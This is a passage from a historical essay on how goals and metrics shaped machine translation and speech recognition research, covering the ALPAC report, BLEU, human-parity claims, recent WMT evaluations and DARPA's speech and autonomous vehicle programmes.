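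This finding meant that even a perfect machine could have saved these agencies at most a few million dollars a year. Hutchins complains that the committee ignored commerce and industry, where demand for translation was growing and was not mainly for Russian science. The complaint is fair if the report is a verdict on machine translation in general, but the agencies had asked for advice on their own spending.

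### How Carroll measured quality

The government had no reliable way to measure the quality of a translation, so Carroll designed one. He took 144 sentences from a Russian book about machines and thought. For each sentence, he obtained six English translations, three by humans and three by machines. Eighteen Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian rated the translations for intelligibility on a scale from 1 (hopeless) to 9 (perfectly clear). No rater saw two translations of the same sentence.

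Carroll measured accuracy indirectly. Each student studied a translated sentence, then read a careful translation of the original and rated how much it added to or changed what they had understood. A high rating meant that the first translation had lost or distorted the meaning. Eighteen people who could read scientific Russian did the same exercise, using the original text instead of the careful translation.

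The students gave the human translations average intelligibility scores of 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. Carroll described a sentence scoring 5 as one whose general idea becomes clear "only after considerable study". The six versions ranked in almost exactly the same order on accuracy. Individual sentences varied widely, and some machine-translated sentences were better than some human-translated ones.

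Carroll's scale gave partial credit, which the Turing test does not. He pointed out that researchers could use it to track how close machines were coming to human translators. A funder could have asked for an average of 6.5 within three years and stopped funding any group that made no progress. The committee praised the method and recommended more work of this kind, but its best-known conclusions depend on a definition that a system either meets or fails.

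### Cost and delay

The committee thought that unedited machine output could be justified only if it saved money. Producing it cost $7.63 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $21.60 for the Joint Publications Research Service's human translations. But people read it more slowly, and the committee valued their time at $10 an hour. It assumed that 1,000 words took 0.08 hours to read in a human translation and 0.16 hours in the machine's. For a document with *N* readers, the saving in dollars per 1,000 words is therefore

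21.60 − 7.63 − 10 × *N* × (0.16 − 0.08) = 13.97 − 0.80*N*.

Machine translation saves $13.17 per 1,000 words when the translation has one reader. The saving becomes a loss at the eighteenth reader, and Hutchins rounds the break-even point to 20. One agency routinely printed 175 copies of a translation, and with 175 readers the loss is more than $125 per 1,000 words.

The reasoning is sound, but two of the inputs are doubtful. The committee took the doubling of reading time from Carroll's experiment, which also timed people while they decided on their ratings. Another study it cited, by the American Institutes for Research, found that readers of unedited output were only 21% slower. On that figure, the machine would stay cheaper up to at least 65 readers. However, readers of unedited output in that study also scored 25% to 29% lower on comprehension, which the formula leaves out. The committee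 also counted every printed copy as a reader, although it warned elsewhere that agencies might be producing translations that nobody read.

The case against post-edited translation was stronger. The US Air Force's Foreign Technology Division in Ohio ran a system that translated about 103,000 words of Russian every working day, and human editors corrected the output. The table compares this approach with the alternatives.

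| Source of translation | Cost per 1,000 Russian words | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force machine with post-editing | $36 | 109 days on average, 44 if urgent |
| Air Force staff translators | $40 | No figure given |
| Air Force outside contractors | $33 | About 75 days for a typical 8,000-word document |
| Joint Publications Research Service | About $22 | 15 days for 50 pages |

Most of the delay occurred away from the computer, as documents waited in queues between steps. Post-editing and laying out the final pages, with their figures and equations, accounted for over 70% of the cost. A better translation program would have reduced the editing but not the layout work.

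### Defining the working systems as failures

ALPAC defined machine translation as "going by algorithm from machine-readable source text to useful target text", with no human translation or editing along the way. The committee wrote that, by this definition, nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text or was about to. As proof, it cited the Georgetown project, which had resorted to post-editing in 1962, and the Air Force, which also used it. Bar-Hillel had recommended post-editing as the sensible course, but the committee treated it as evidence of failure.

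In the committee's own trial, post-editing slowed the fastest translators and sped up the slowest. Twenty-three translators translated one passage from Russian and corrected a machine translation of another, averaging 8.7 words a minute on both tasks. The four fastest dropped from a combined 65 words a minute to 42 when post-editing, while the four slowest rose from 21 to 34. Eight people found post-editing harder than translating, eight found it easier, and the rest saw little difference. An agency could have given the machine's output to its slower translators and had the faster ones translate from scratch. The committee left the difference between fast and slow translators out of the body of the report. It wrote that post-editing took as long as translation, though people said they would do it for less money and the Air Force's own figures showed it to be faster. It also quoted at length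 a physicist who disliked post-editing.

Unedited output also satisfied some users. Hutchins (2005) writes in *The history of machine translation in a nutshell* that the early systems, despite their poor quality, met many recipients' need for information in a hurry. But the committee had heard that Air Force readers generally found unedited translations unsatisfactory. Both accounts could be true, since someone deciding whether an article is worth translating properly can use a rougher translation than someone who has to rely on it.

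The Air Force system would have compared poorly even under a broader definition of machine translation. Its translations cost more and took longer than those of the Joint Publications Research Service, and science editors generally ranked them lower, though they compared only five documents from each source. But the narrow definition let the committee announce that machine translation did not exist, when its evidence showed only that one working system was poor value for one group of customers.

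### The comparison with 1954

The committee printed extracts from four recent machine translations of a Russian article on space biology, and they are hard to read. One system translated "cells of different tissues" as "cages of different fabrics", because the Russian words for "cell" and "tissue" also mean "cage" and "fabric". Another translated "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets". The committee then printed eleven sentences from the 1954 Georgetown-IBM system, including "TNT is produced from coal", and remarked that these older samples were more readable than the recent ones.

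Garvin had built his program around the sentences it translated, while the later systems were translating an article that nobody had prepared them for. A reader who did not know this could easily conclude from the comparison that the field had gone backwards in ten years. Hutchins calls the comparison a major flaw in the committee's method, and adds that two of the four later systems were still experimental, which the committee did not mention.

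The committee acknowledged that the 1954 text was "simple, or selected", and called the early results "deceptively encouraging". It may have meant to expose the old demonstration as much as to criticise the new systems. If so, it chose a poor method. A fair test would have been to run the 1954 program on the space biology article, and the program would have failed immediately because it lacked the vocabulary.

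### The $20 million

The committee said the government had spent "some $20 million on machine translation and closely related subjects" in ten years. Its list of grants adds up to $19,806,696. Hutchins thinks the true figure for machine translation research in the United States was closer to $12 million or $13 million. The list includes about $1.4 million for linguistic research at the University of Pennsylvania that even people at the time did not consider directly related to translation, about $100,000 for a group in Cambridge, England, and $59,000 for the committee itself. He also suspects that up to two-thirds of the Air Force's $9.6 million went to developing computer equipment.

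His estimate for the Air Force matters most but is the least certain, because the list gives only yearly totals for the armed services. Even the lower figure is more than five times what ARPA gave MIT in 1963 and about 150 times the grants for the first Loebner Prize contest.

### What the committee recommended

The report recommended spending in two areas, although people remember it as an attack on research. The first was computational linguistics, the use of computers to study language, which the committee wanted agencies to support as a science without expecting any practical benefit to translation. The second was the improvement of translation itself, including better ways to measure quality, faster human translation, studies of delays and tests of machine aids. Hutchins lists only the proposals in the second area and says the recommendations failed to support any kind of language processing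 by computer. This is wrong, because computational linguistics comes first on the committee's page of recommendations.

Pierce added a statement before publication because some of the academy's reviewers feared that the report, read alone, would end support for computational linguistics as well as machine translation. He asked for $2.5 million to $3 million a year, enough for four or five centres. The committee thought the government had been spending less than that on machine translation, an average of about $2 million a year. He wanted large projects because experiments with miniature models of language had "proved seriously deceptive in the past", and the 1954 demonstration was the obvious example.

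The committee was also enthusiastic about machine aids. At a West German military translation agency in Mannheim, translators underlined the technical terms they did not know, and a computer printed a glossary of those terms in the order they appeared. In a small trial, translators using ordinary dictionaries took 66% longer on average than those with a glossary, who made a third fewer errors. The computer only looked up words, a task American laboratories could have programmed years earlier.

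Hutchins agrees with much of this. He thinks the committee was right that machine translation was too poor to justify the money spent on it, and right to call for translators' aids and more basic research.

### Two possible errors

Two possible errors in this history need separate evidence. The first is that funders and researchers pursued too high a goal. Bar-Hillel had warned the Office of Naval Research about this in 1959, yet the Navy's yearly spending on machine translation tripled from $50,000 to $150,000 between 1961 and 1964. The Mannheim glossaries show that a cheaper and more useful approach was available. Post-editing, the alternative Bar-Hillel favoured, did less well when the Air Force tried it.

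This part of the charge is stronger than anything critics have shown about chess or the Turing test, but it does not apply to all of the $12 million. The grant lists do not record which projects aimed at fully automatic translation, and the Air Force had settled for post-editing by 1964. Some of the work was also useful outside translation. The committee said the work's most important result was its effect on linguistics. Researchers who programmed computers to analyse the grammar of ordinary sentences found that most had several possible structures, which few linguists had suspected. Hutchins says later scholars would dispute how much linguistics owed to machine translation.

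The second possible error is the committee's. It defined machine translation as the most ambitious version of the goal, and reported that nobody had achieved it for general scientific text. A funder who hears that machine translation does not exist is more likely to stop paying than one who accepts that the goal is too high, and who can then lower it and keep the researchers, as Bar-Hillel wanted.

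The committee thought it wise to "press forward undaunted, in the name of science", rather than stop all work, and it estimated the costs of unedited output, post-editing and translators' aids separately. Some projects had lost their funding before it reported, including Georgetown's in 1963. But Hutchins says the report ended substantial American support for about twenty years and persuaded other scientists that machine translation was hopeless. The committee had good evidence that the machines of 1964 were poor value for agencies that read Russian, but very little evidence of how useful they might be to anyone else.

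## Translation goals after ALPAC, 1966 to 2026

After the ALPAC report, American agencies largely stopped paying for research on machine translation. Sponsors in Canada and Europe continued to fund it for their own goals, and in the late 1980s IBM developed a method that needed no linguistic rules. Researchers who took up such methods wanted a quick way to check whether a change had helped. Most of them adopted a score called BLEU, and raising it then became a goal in itself.

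### How far American funding fell

Funding fell steeply, but Hutchins, the main historian of the decline, has given different estimates of how long it lasted. In 1996 he put it at about twenty years. He later wrote that American research had virtually ended for "over a decade" (*Machine translation over fifty years*, 2001) and for one decade (*Machine Translation*, 2010). The estimates differ partly because some kinds of support returned sooner than others. The Air Force installed a new translation system in 1970, but large research grants did not return until about 1992. None of these accounts gives yearly spending after 1966, so the best evidence is the fate of individual projects.

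Like Georgetown's project, those at the universities of Washington and Michigan (1962), Harvard (1964) and MIT (1965) ended before the committee reported. Wayne State University continued until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975. The German company Siemens revived the Texas project in 1978, and it led to a commercial German-English system called METAL. ALPAC discouraged agencies from starting replacement projects, but it did not suddenly end a thriving programme.

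The ALPAC report also damaged machine translation's reputation. Researchers in information retrieval lost interest in the field, and Hutchins recalls that for years an interest in it was "almost shameful". In 1984 a conference panel was still discussing when the next ALPAC report might arrive.

In *The Future of MT*, Troike (1976) thought the committee's conclusion "not strictly justified", because scientists at Oak Ridge and at Euratom in Italy had chosen machine translation over human translation when offered both. Yet he called the funding cut "timely", since the existing programmes had largely exhausted their possibilities. The systems still running in 1976 were based on research nearly twenty years old and produced thousands of usable translations a year. If he was right, the cut prevented few new ideas at first, and its main harm was that nobody improved the systems people were already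 using.

### Rough output, weather forecasts and Eurotra

Peter Toma left the Georgetown project in 1962 to start a company. ALPAC printed a sample from one of his experimental systems among its four examples of poor output. That system was a forerunner of Systran, which the Air Force installed in 1970 to translate Russian. The Commission of the European Communities bought an English-French version in 1976 and later added most of its other languages.

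Systran's users accepted rough output when they needed information quickly, and edited it when they needed a better translation. Xerox's technical writers used a limited vocabulary and simple sentence structures, which almost eliminated post-editing when Systran translated their manuals. Progress was still slow, and Pigott (1993), who worked on Systran at the Commission, remembered a project that "for years on end appeared to have so little chance of success".

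The University of Montreal chose a much narrower task: translating Canadian weather forecasts, which use few words and a small set of sentence patterns. Its Météo system went into daily use in 1976 and passed sentences it could not analyse to human translators. The same group then tried aircraft maintenance manuals, which also seem restricted but contain long strings of nouns whose relationships a program has to work out. The project ended in 1981 without solving that problem. Météo's success therefore depended on a careful choice of subject, and its methods did not carry over easily even to another technical subject.

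Eurotra was far more ambitious. The European Community wanted an advanced system for translating among all its official languages, of which there were nine after Spain and Portugal joined in 1986, making 72 directions of translation. The design did not provide for human help during translation, so the Community's goal was close to the one ALPAC had declared out of reach. The Council of Ministers approved the programme in 1982 with 16 million ECU (the Community's accounting unit) for five and a half years, and later extensions raised the cost.

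By the end of the 1980s, Eurotra had no prospect of producing a working system. Hutchins credits it with achieving its secondary aim of encouraging research on language and computers across Europe. Some of its work also went into a Danish system for translating patents. A sponsor might reasonably pay for these results, but they were not what the programme had promised.

The Commission funded Eurotra while its own staff developed Systran, which makes the comparison unusually direct. Systran, the older and cruder design, produced translations that people used, while the more advanced Eurotra did not. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Systran added languages one pair at a time, whereas Eurotra's goal required its designers to plan for all of them at once. If they had aimed first at one useful pair, they could have found out much earlier whether their design worked.

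### Learning from parallel texts

Until the late 1980s, nearly all translation systems relied on rules that linguists wrote. A group at IBM's research centre in Yorktown Heights, New York, had seen statistical methods succeed in speech recognition and tried them on translation. Its system, Candide, learned from the Canadian Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates in English and French.

To translate a French sentence, Candide looked for the English sentence with the highest value of

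P(English) × P(French | English).

The first term is the probability that someone would write the English sentence, which favours fluent English. The second is the probability that a translator would turn it into the given French sentence, which favours accuracy. IBM estimated the second term from pairs of matching sentences. At the start, any French word in a pair might correspond to any English word. But if *la maison* appears opposite "the house" and *la fleur* opposite "the flower", *la* has appeared with "the" twice and with each of the other words once. The program raises the probability that *la* means "the", which makes *maison* more likely to mean "house", and repeats the calculation over the whole collection until the estimates stop changing much.

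Peter Brown and his IBM colleagues described a first test of their translation program in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (1990). Of 73 French sentences, the program translated four exactly as Hansard had and 18 in different words with the same meaning. Another 13 were legitimate translations with a somewhat different meaning, for a total of 35 acceptable translations, or 48%. The result surprised specialists because the program contained no grammar of either language.

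American public funding resumed soon afterwards. DARPA supported Candide and Pangloss, a project at three universities that relied more on linguistic knowledge than Candide did. In DARPA's evaluations of 1992 and 1993, judges rated Candide's English as more fluent than Systran's but less accurate. Pedtke (1997) wrote that the US government's use of machine translation had grown faster in the previous five years than at any time in its 40-year history.

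ALPAC may have delayed this breakthrough by twenty years. Weaver had suggested statistical methods in 1949, and in the 1950s the RAND Corporation ran statistical analyses of Russian physics texts, then used post-editors' corrections to improve its dictionary and rules. A group with steady funding might have gone on to use parallel texts.

But Canada, France, Germany and Japan kept paying for research throughout the gap, and no group in those countries built a system like Candide before IBM did. In 1981 Makoto Nagao of Kyoto University proposed translating by analogy with stored examples, but experiments began only towards the end of the decade. This suggests that American grants alone would not have removed the main obstacle.

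Data and computing power are the most likely candidates. IBM had about 100 million words of English Hansard in electronic form, with the matching French text. At six characters a word, the English half would have filled about 7.5 million punched cards. The first experiments used only a small part of this, so a determined funder in the 1970s could have paid typists to prepare a usable collection. Computers of the time would still have been very slow to estimate the probabilities.

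Opinion within the field was also an obstacle. In 1988, one reviewer of an IBM conference paper objected that "the crude force of computers is not science". The funding gap may have caused a delay of a few years by scattering people who might have tried the idea sooner, but the evidence does not support a delay of two decades.

### BLEU

Statistical systems had many adjustable parts, and developers wanted to test changes every day. Human judges were too slow and expensive for this. In 2002 Kishore Papineni and three IBM colleagues proposed an automatic score, BLEU, which measures how closely a machine's output matches one or more human translations called references. The formula is

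BLEU = BP × exp(Σ *w*ₙ log *p*ₙ), summed over *n* = 1 to 4.

- *p*ₙ is the share of *n*-word sequences in the output that also occur in a reference. A sequence earns credit only as many times as it occurs there, so a program cannot do well by repeating "the".
- *w*ₙ is the weight given to each length of sequence, normally ¼. The exponential of the weighted logarithms is then the geometric mean of the four shares.
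- BP is the brevity penalty. It is 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference, and exp(1 − *r*/*c*) if the output is shorter, where *r* is the length of the reference in words and *c* the length of the output. Without it, a program could score well by translating only the easy phrases.

Suppose the reference translation is the nine-word sentence "the little boy found his box in the playpen". Output A, "the boy found his box in the playpen", leaves out "little". Output B, "the little boy found his box in the pencil", replaces "playpen" with "pencil", the kind of mistake Bar-Hillel had in mind.

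| Part of the score | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| Single words, *p*₁ | 8/8 | 8/9 |
| Two-word sequences, *p*₂ | 6/7 | 7/8 |
| Three-word sequences, *p*₃ | 5/6 | 6/7 |
| Four-word sequences, *p*₄ | 4/5 | 5/6 |
| Geometric mean | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Brevity penalty | exp(1 − 9/8) = 0.88 | 1 |
| BLEU | 0.77 | 0.86 |

The nonsensical sentence scores higher than a good paraphrase, "a young lad discovered the toy chest inside the playpen", which scores zero because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference. BLEU's inventors knew it was unreliable for single sentences and meant matches to be totaled over a whole test set, where they expected such errors to even out. They reported a correlation of 0.99 with the average ratings of English-speaking judges. However, this came from only five sets of translations, two by people and three by commercial programs, and the programs were easy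 to tell apart from the people.

BLEU gave partial credit to imperfect translations, which ALPAC's definition of machine translation had not. From 2003, developers also commonly optimised their systems for BLEU, using a program that adjusted the settings to raise the score on a trial set.

In *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (2006), Chris Callison-Burch, Miles Osborne and Philipp Koehn showed that the pieces of one 18-word output could be put in 40,320 orders without lowering its score, though most of those orders would be gibberish. They also noted that the entry human judges ranked first in an official 2005 evaluation of Arabic-English systems came only sixth on BLEU. English speakers who knew no Arabic had edited that entry's output, which made it more readable but didn't necessarily bring it closer to the wording of the reference translation.

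Their third example was Systran, which human judges preferred to two statistical systems with higher BLEU scores. The statistical systems had learned from the same kind of text as the references and tended to pick the same phrases, while Systran's rules often produced different but acceptable ones. Callison-Burch and his co-authors concluded that BLEU was suitable for tracking changes to one system or comparing very similar ones, but not for comparing systems built in different ways.

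Most researchers went on using BLEU for both purposes. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021), by Benjamin Marie, Atsushi Fujita and Raphael Rubino, surveyed 769 machine translation papers from 2010 to 2020 and found that 98.8% reported BLEU and 74.3% used no other measure of quality. Researchers proposed at least 108 other automatic scores during that decade, but few people besides their inventors used them. Many papers also claimed an improvement from a small difference in BLEU without testing whether it could be due to chance. The survey is strong evidence that BLEU dominated how researchers reported their work, but it does not show how many of the claimed improvements were false.

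### The claim of human parity

By 2018 neural networks had replaced Candide's successors, and that year Microsoft announced that its system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. Hany Hassan and his colleagues defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the ratings people gave the machine's translations and those they gave a person's. Bilingual crowd workers scored sentences from a public test set one at a time, and the system's average score was about the same as that of professional translations Microsoft had commissioned.

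Under this definition, careless raters make a pass easier, which is the weakness Hayes and Ford found in the Turing test. Even professional raters vary a great deal in how they score translations. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on Tencent's translation models, describes ten professional annotators who scored the same 651 translations out of 100. Their scores for a given translation had an average standard deviation of nearly 16 points.

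Two groups repeated the comparison with Microsoft's published translations. In one, Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk (2018) asked professional translators to choose the more accurate of two versions. When the translators saw single sentences, they chose the machine's version 50% of the time and the human's 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When they saw whole articles, they chose the human's version 52% of the time and the machine's 37%. Readers of a whole article can notice errors that don't show in a single sentence, such as a name that the machine translates in two different ways.

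Antonio Toral and colleagues (2018) changed the source texts and the raters. About half the Chinese sentences in the test set were themselves translations from English. Translated text tends to be simpler, and translating it back into its original language is easier than translating something new. Human translations were significantly better than machine translations on sentences first written in Chinese, but there was no significant difference on the others. Professional translators also saw a wider gap between human and machine translations than non-professionals did.

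Microsoft's system met the company's own definition of parity and was a real advance. But the re-evaluations showed that parity applied to isolated sentences, some of them easy, as judged by people who were not translators, which was much less than a reader of the announcement would have expected.

### The WMT evaluations of 2025 and 2026

WMT, an annual conference on machine translation, now follows most of the advice that came out of this dispute. For its 2025 evaluation, the organisers chose hard texts, all first written in the source language, and supplied them as whole documents. For most language pairs, human raters marked the errors in each passage and then scored it out of 100. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 16 language pairs.

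Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best machine system, or tied for best, in 14 of the language pairs. Fifteen pairs included a professional human translation. Gemini did as well as the human translation or better in ten of these, including English into Russian and Czech into German, and significantly worse in five, including English into Japanese. The gap was large in Icelandic, where the human translation scored 87.5 points and Gemini scored 77.6.

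In Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, Gemini outscored the human translation by 9.8 points to 9.6, but raters found both almost unusable. Outscoring a human translation therefore doesn't guarantee a good translation. Tom Kocmi, one of the organisers, told Slator that claims of human parity are unreliable, and that WMT's human translators worked under time pressure and were not allowed to edit machine output. Beating them is therefore a lower standard than beating a carefully revised published translation.

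The 2025 evaluation also produced a case of Goodhart's law. By then, researchers had moved beyond BLEU to automatic scores from neural networks trained on human ratings and from language models used as judges. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first on a combination of such scores for every language pair except English-Bhojpuri. Its developers had used closely related scores as a training signal. Human raters generally placed it lower, and in Egyptian Arabic they gave it 3.2 points out of 100, compared with 77.0 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For that pair, systems often wrote in Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, a mistake that automatic scores can easily miss. The training still had value, since Shy-hunyuan-MT was the best of the small open systems in ten pairs. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, had warned that the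 automatic ranking might be biased and that human ratings would replace it.

WMT met again in Budapest in October 2026. *North Small Translate* (2026), from the AI company Cohere, describes an earlier WMT test set as mostly "solved" by the best systems and the 2026 one as much more difficult. The organisers compared automatic scores with human judgements. According to the figures that *Hy-MT3* reproduces, a multilingual version of BLEU scored 0.885 out of 1 for ranking whole systems as people did, behind Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash acting as a judge (0.924) but ahead of xCOMET (0.822), a neural score from the generation meant to replace BLEU. BLEU was much weaker on individual passages, at 0.566 compared with Gemini's 0.736.

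BLEU's respectable result may be partly due to a change in the references. WMT (2026) announced that any references would be machine translations that people had edited or that an automatic process had selected and reviewed. Such references probably share more phrasing with machine output than translations written from scratch would. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) similarly raises the possibility that language models used as judges favour edited machine output because it stays close to the structure of the source.

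ALPAC counted post-editing as proof that machine translation had failed, but WMT now measures machines against a standard produced by post-editing. People still have reason to edit machine translations. Tencent's automatic judge found at least one accuracy problem in 56% of 5,000 everyday translations by Tencent's previous model. The company's new model reduced the share with mistranslations by 43%.

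### Whether ALPAC's aftermath and BLEU misdirected research

ALPAC's aftermath clearly meets the first condition for misdirection, because a famous goal went unmet and agencies withdrew funding, though some had begun to do so earlier. It partly meets the second condition, that the work they shut down was valuable. Systran grew out of work that ALPAC had presented as a failure, and the Air Force and the European Commission used it for decades. But the rule-based research of 1966 was probably close to its limits, and the statistical research that eventually replaced it had barely begun.

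An American agency could have done better by funding modest projects, such as systems as limited as Météo or the translators' aids that the committee itself recommended. Companies began selling integrated sets of such aids only in the early 1990s. It is therefore fair to say that ALPAC misdirected work on practical tools, where the United States probably lost a decade or more. The larger claim that it held back modern machine translation is weak.

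The survey of 769 papers shows that BLEU also directed an enormous amount of effort, but much of what it rewarded proved useful beyond the score itself. While pursuing higher BLEU scores, researchers moved from Candide's methods to neural networks, and human raters agreed that the new systems were far better. This period of translation research also produced the attention mechanism, which later spread throughout AI. BLEU favoured these changes, so it did not push the whole field the wrong way.

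BLEU misdirected some individual projects and comparisons, but the evidence does not show that it misdirected machine translation as a whole. Researchers used it to compare unlike systems and to claim tiny improvements, and some good ideas probably looked worse than they were. From at least 2006, they had the better option of using BLEU for daily testing and human judges for important claims. WMT used human judges every year, which gave the field a regular check on BLEU.

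## Two DARPA programmes with measurable targets

BLEU became a target by accident, after researchers had adopted it as a quick way to check their work. In two earlier programmes, DARPA, the US defence research agency, deliberately specified what a machine should do, and by what date, before anyone built it. Its speech programme of 1971 to 1976 had to meet one specification after five years. Its driverless vehicle of the mid-1980s had to pass a demonstration at least once a year. The engineers did most of what DARPA had asked in both cases, but DARPA still ended the projects.

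### Pierce's attack on speech recognition

In 1969 John Pierce, who had chaired ALPAC, attacked speech recognition research in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* that Furui (2015) summarises under the same title. Pierce thought that people hear very little of what others say and fill in the rest from what they already know. On a noisy train, a native English speaker can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner cannot. He concluded that a general-purpose machine would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language, and he saw no prospect of one. He expected very little from special-purpose machines, and he called the research a deception and a waste of money that had produced no solid basic knowledge.

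Bell Laboratories, where Pierce worked, stopped its speech recognition research. According to Furui, the work resumed some years later, when Itakura, a researcher on loan from the Japanese telephone company NTT, arrived.

### The specification of 1971

According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), Lawrence Roberts, who ran DARPA's computing office, started the Speech Understanding Research programme in 1971 against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. He wanted a machine that could understand 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers, who included Allen Newell and J. C. R. Licklider, persuaded him to settle for 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and hoped to continue for another five. The five-year total of $15 million was slightly more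 than Hutchins's estimate for all American research on machine translation before ALPAC.

The advisers asked for a semantic error below 10%, meaning that a program had to misinterpret fewer than one in ten sentences. Mishearing a small word did not count as an error if the program still got the meaning right. The advisers also limited computing power to rule out programs that needed hours for each sentence.

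Harpy, which Carnegie Mellon University first demonstrated in September 1976, came closest to the target. In *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, Raj Reddy, who led the university's speech group, compares Harpy with the specification. The table follows his comparison.

| | Specification, 1971 | Harpy, 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Speakers | Many, with slight tuning for each | Men and women, with tuning for each |
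| Setting | Quiet room | Computer terminal room |
| Language | Artificial grammar for one task | Requests for documents, with 33 possible next words on average |
| Semantic error | Under 10% | 5% |
| Computing per second of speech | About 300 million instructions | About 28 million instructions |

### How Harpy worked

Harpy grew out of two earlier Carnegie Mellon programs. Hearsay-I, from 1972, had separate modules for sounds, grammar and meaning, which proposed and checked guesses about what the speaker had said. Dragon, which James Baker completed in 1974, put everything into a single network. Each path through the network was one allowed way of pronouncing one allowed sentence, and the program compared all the paths with the recording at once. It made fewer mistakes than Hearsay-I but ran five to ten times slower.

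Harpy kept the single network. Before anyone spoke, the program worked out every word sequence its grammar allowed, replaced each word with its possible pronunciations, and adjusted those pronunciations where neighbouring words run together. When someone spoke, it cut the recording into short segments and compared each one with stored examples of that person's speech sounds. It then moved through the network from left to right, keeping a running score for each path.

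Harpy saved time by following only the best paths, a method now called beam search. Suppose that after a few segments the leading path scores 90, a second scores 86 and a third scores 40. The program keeps the first two and drops the third. If the next sounds fit the second path better, that path takes the lead and the program doesn't have to go back. But Harpy could drop the correct path if it scored badly at the start. Dragon avoided this mistake by following every path to the end.

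Harpy owed much of its success to its restricted grammar. If any of the 1,011 words could appear in any position, there would be about a million billion possible five-word sentences. With 33 choices at each step, there are about 39 million. Results from the university's other large system, Hearsay-II, give some idea of how much this helped. It misunderstood 16% of sentences with Harpy's grammar and 26% with a more complex one. Those figures come from about 100 sentences that its developers had also used for training, so it would probably have done worse on new ones.

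The specification allowed an artificial grammar, so Harpy's designers broke no rules. But they met the target without building a machine that could handle ordinary speech. Reddy acknowledged that the method used a lot of memory and would not extend easily to more than 10,000 words, roughly the vocabulary Roberts had originally wanted. Reddy did not think the problem insurmountable.

### Success or failure

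DARPA and its contractors never agreed on whether the programme had succeeded. They had not settled the details of the final tests at the start, and after the results came in, some researchers and DARPA managers decided that the programme had missed its objectives. Reddy, whose group had the best results, called it one of the few five-year predictions in AI to come true on time and within budget. Nobody tested another system, which SRI and the System Development Corporation had built together. DARPA ended the programme in 1976 and did not pay for the second five years.

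On his figures, Harpy met the specification as written. The specification left open how freely people could combine the 1,000 words, which largely determines how hard the task is. Someone could therefore accept the 5% error rate and still doubt that the machine understood speech in any useful sense. A better test might not have saved the funding, though. Harpy cost about $5 for each sentence it processed, and no one in the armed forces was waiting for it. In an essay on DARPA's computing work, the Good Science Project describes George Heilmeier, who ran the agency when the programme ended, as the first prominent example of a director who took a narrow view of military usefulness.

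The techniques that lasted longest came from the systems that Harpy beat. Hearsay-II's modules shared their guesses through a common store of data called a blackboard, and AI researchers later used this design for many other problems. Dragon used hidden Markov models, a statistical method that treats speech as the observable result of a hidden sequence of states, each with a certain probability of following the last. Harpy's designers dropped those probabilities, but Baker and his wife Janet, who had worked on speech with him at Carnegie Mellon, continued with the statistical approach at IBM and founded Dragon Systems in 1982. In 1997 the company released a general-purpose dictation program with a 23,000-word vocabulary.

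Pierce was therefore right that general speech recognition was a long way off, but wrong that it would require something like a native speaker's intelligence. The Bakers' program instead used the probability that certain words follow one another, a crude substitute for the knowledge Pierce had in mind.

The speech target clearly directed money, but the research it paid for proved useful in later work, so it does not count as misdirection. DARPA cannot take all the credit, since IBM paid for its own research and, as the National Research Council notes, some scholars trace hidden Markov models largely to engineers and statisticians outside AI. DARPA's decision to stop funding is harder to defend, because it withdrew substantial money from valuable work. It would have been better to continue with the second phase Roberts had already planned, and the two sides could have agreed on a test for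 it. DARPA did not fund speech recognition on a large scale again until 1984. This time its managers and researchers agreed on the evaluation methods in advance, and yearly tests spread the best techniques quickly between laboratories, though they may also have discouraged unusual approaches.

### A driverless vehicle with a timetable

The 1984 funding for speech research came from Strategic Computing, a much larger programme that ran until 1993. Its founding plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), estimated that the first five years would cost about $600 million. The plan included three military applications chosen to "pull" the technology along: an assistant for fighter pilots, a system to help naval commanders plan battles, and a self-driving vehicle.

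Robert Kahn, who had conceived the programme, did not want it to promise applications by set dates, because he thought research was too uncertain. He thought DARPA should build up general abilities and let uses follow. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, believed Congress would not pay for a "technology base" unless someone explained what it would do and when, and he got his way.

The plan's example of an autonomous land vehicle was a scout that could travel 50 km across country at up to 60 km/h. Its vision system would need to run 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, at least 250 times what the most powerful conventional computers of the day could manage, on equipment weighing no more than 500 pounds. Clinton Kelly, who managed the applications, asked vision researchers what they could achieve by when. He found their answers too cautious and "sort of added twenty percent", as he told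 Roland and Shiman for their standard history, *Strategic Computing* (2002). The researchers objected, and he settled for a schedule that they considered too hard, although he thought it was too easy.

DARPA gave the main contract to the aerospace company Martin Marietta in August 1984. The table takes results from Roland and Shiman, and planned speeds and further results from the National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002).

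| Date | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | 1 km of fairly straight paved road, with the vision system in control at least 75% of the time | 1,016 m at 3.5 km/h, 86% of it under visual control |
| November 1985 | 10 km/h on straight road and 3 km/h on a sharp curve, then turn round and return | Passed |
| 1986 | Start avoiding obstacles on the road | 10 km/h over 4 km in 1986, with engineers still adding obstacle avoidance that summer |
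| August 1987 | Up to 5 km/h off the road | First cross-country drive; 3.5 to 5 km/h in trials over the next year |
| November 1987 | Top speed of 20 km/h and average of 10 km/h on the road | Top speed of 20 km/h and average of 14 km/h |
| 1989 | 10 km/h off the road | Cancelled in 1988 |
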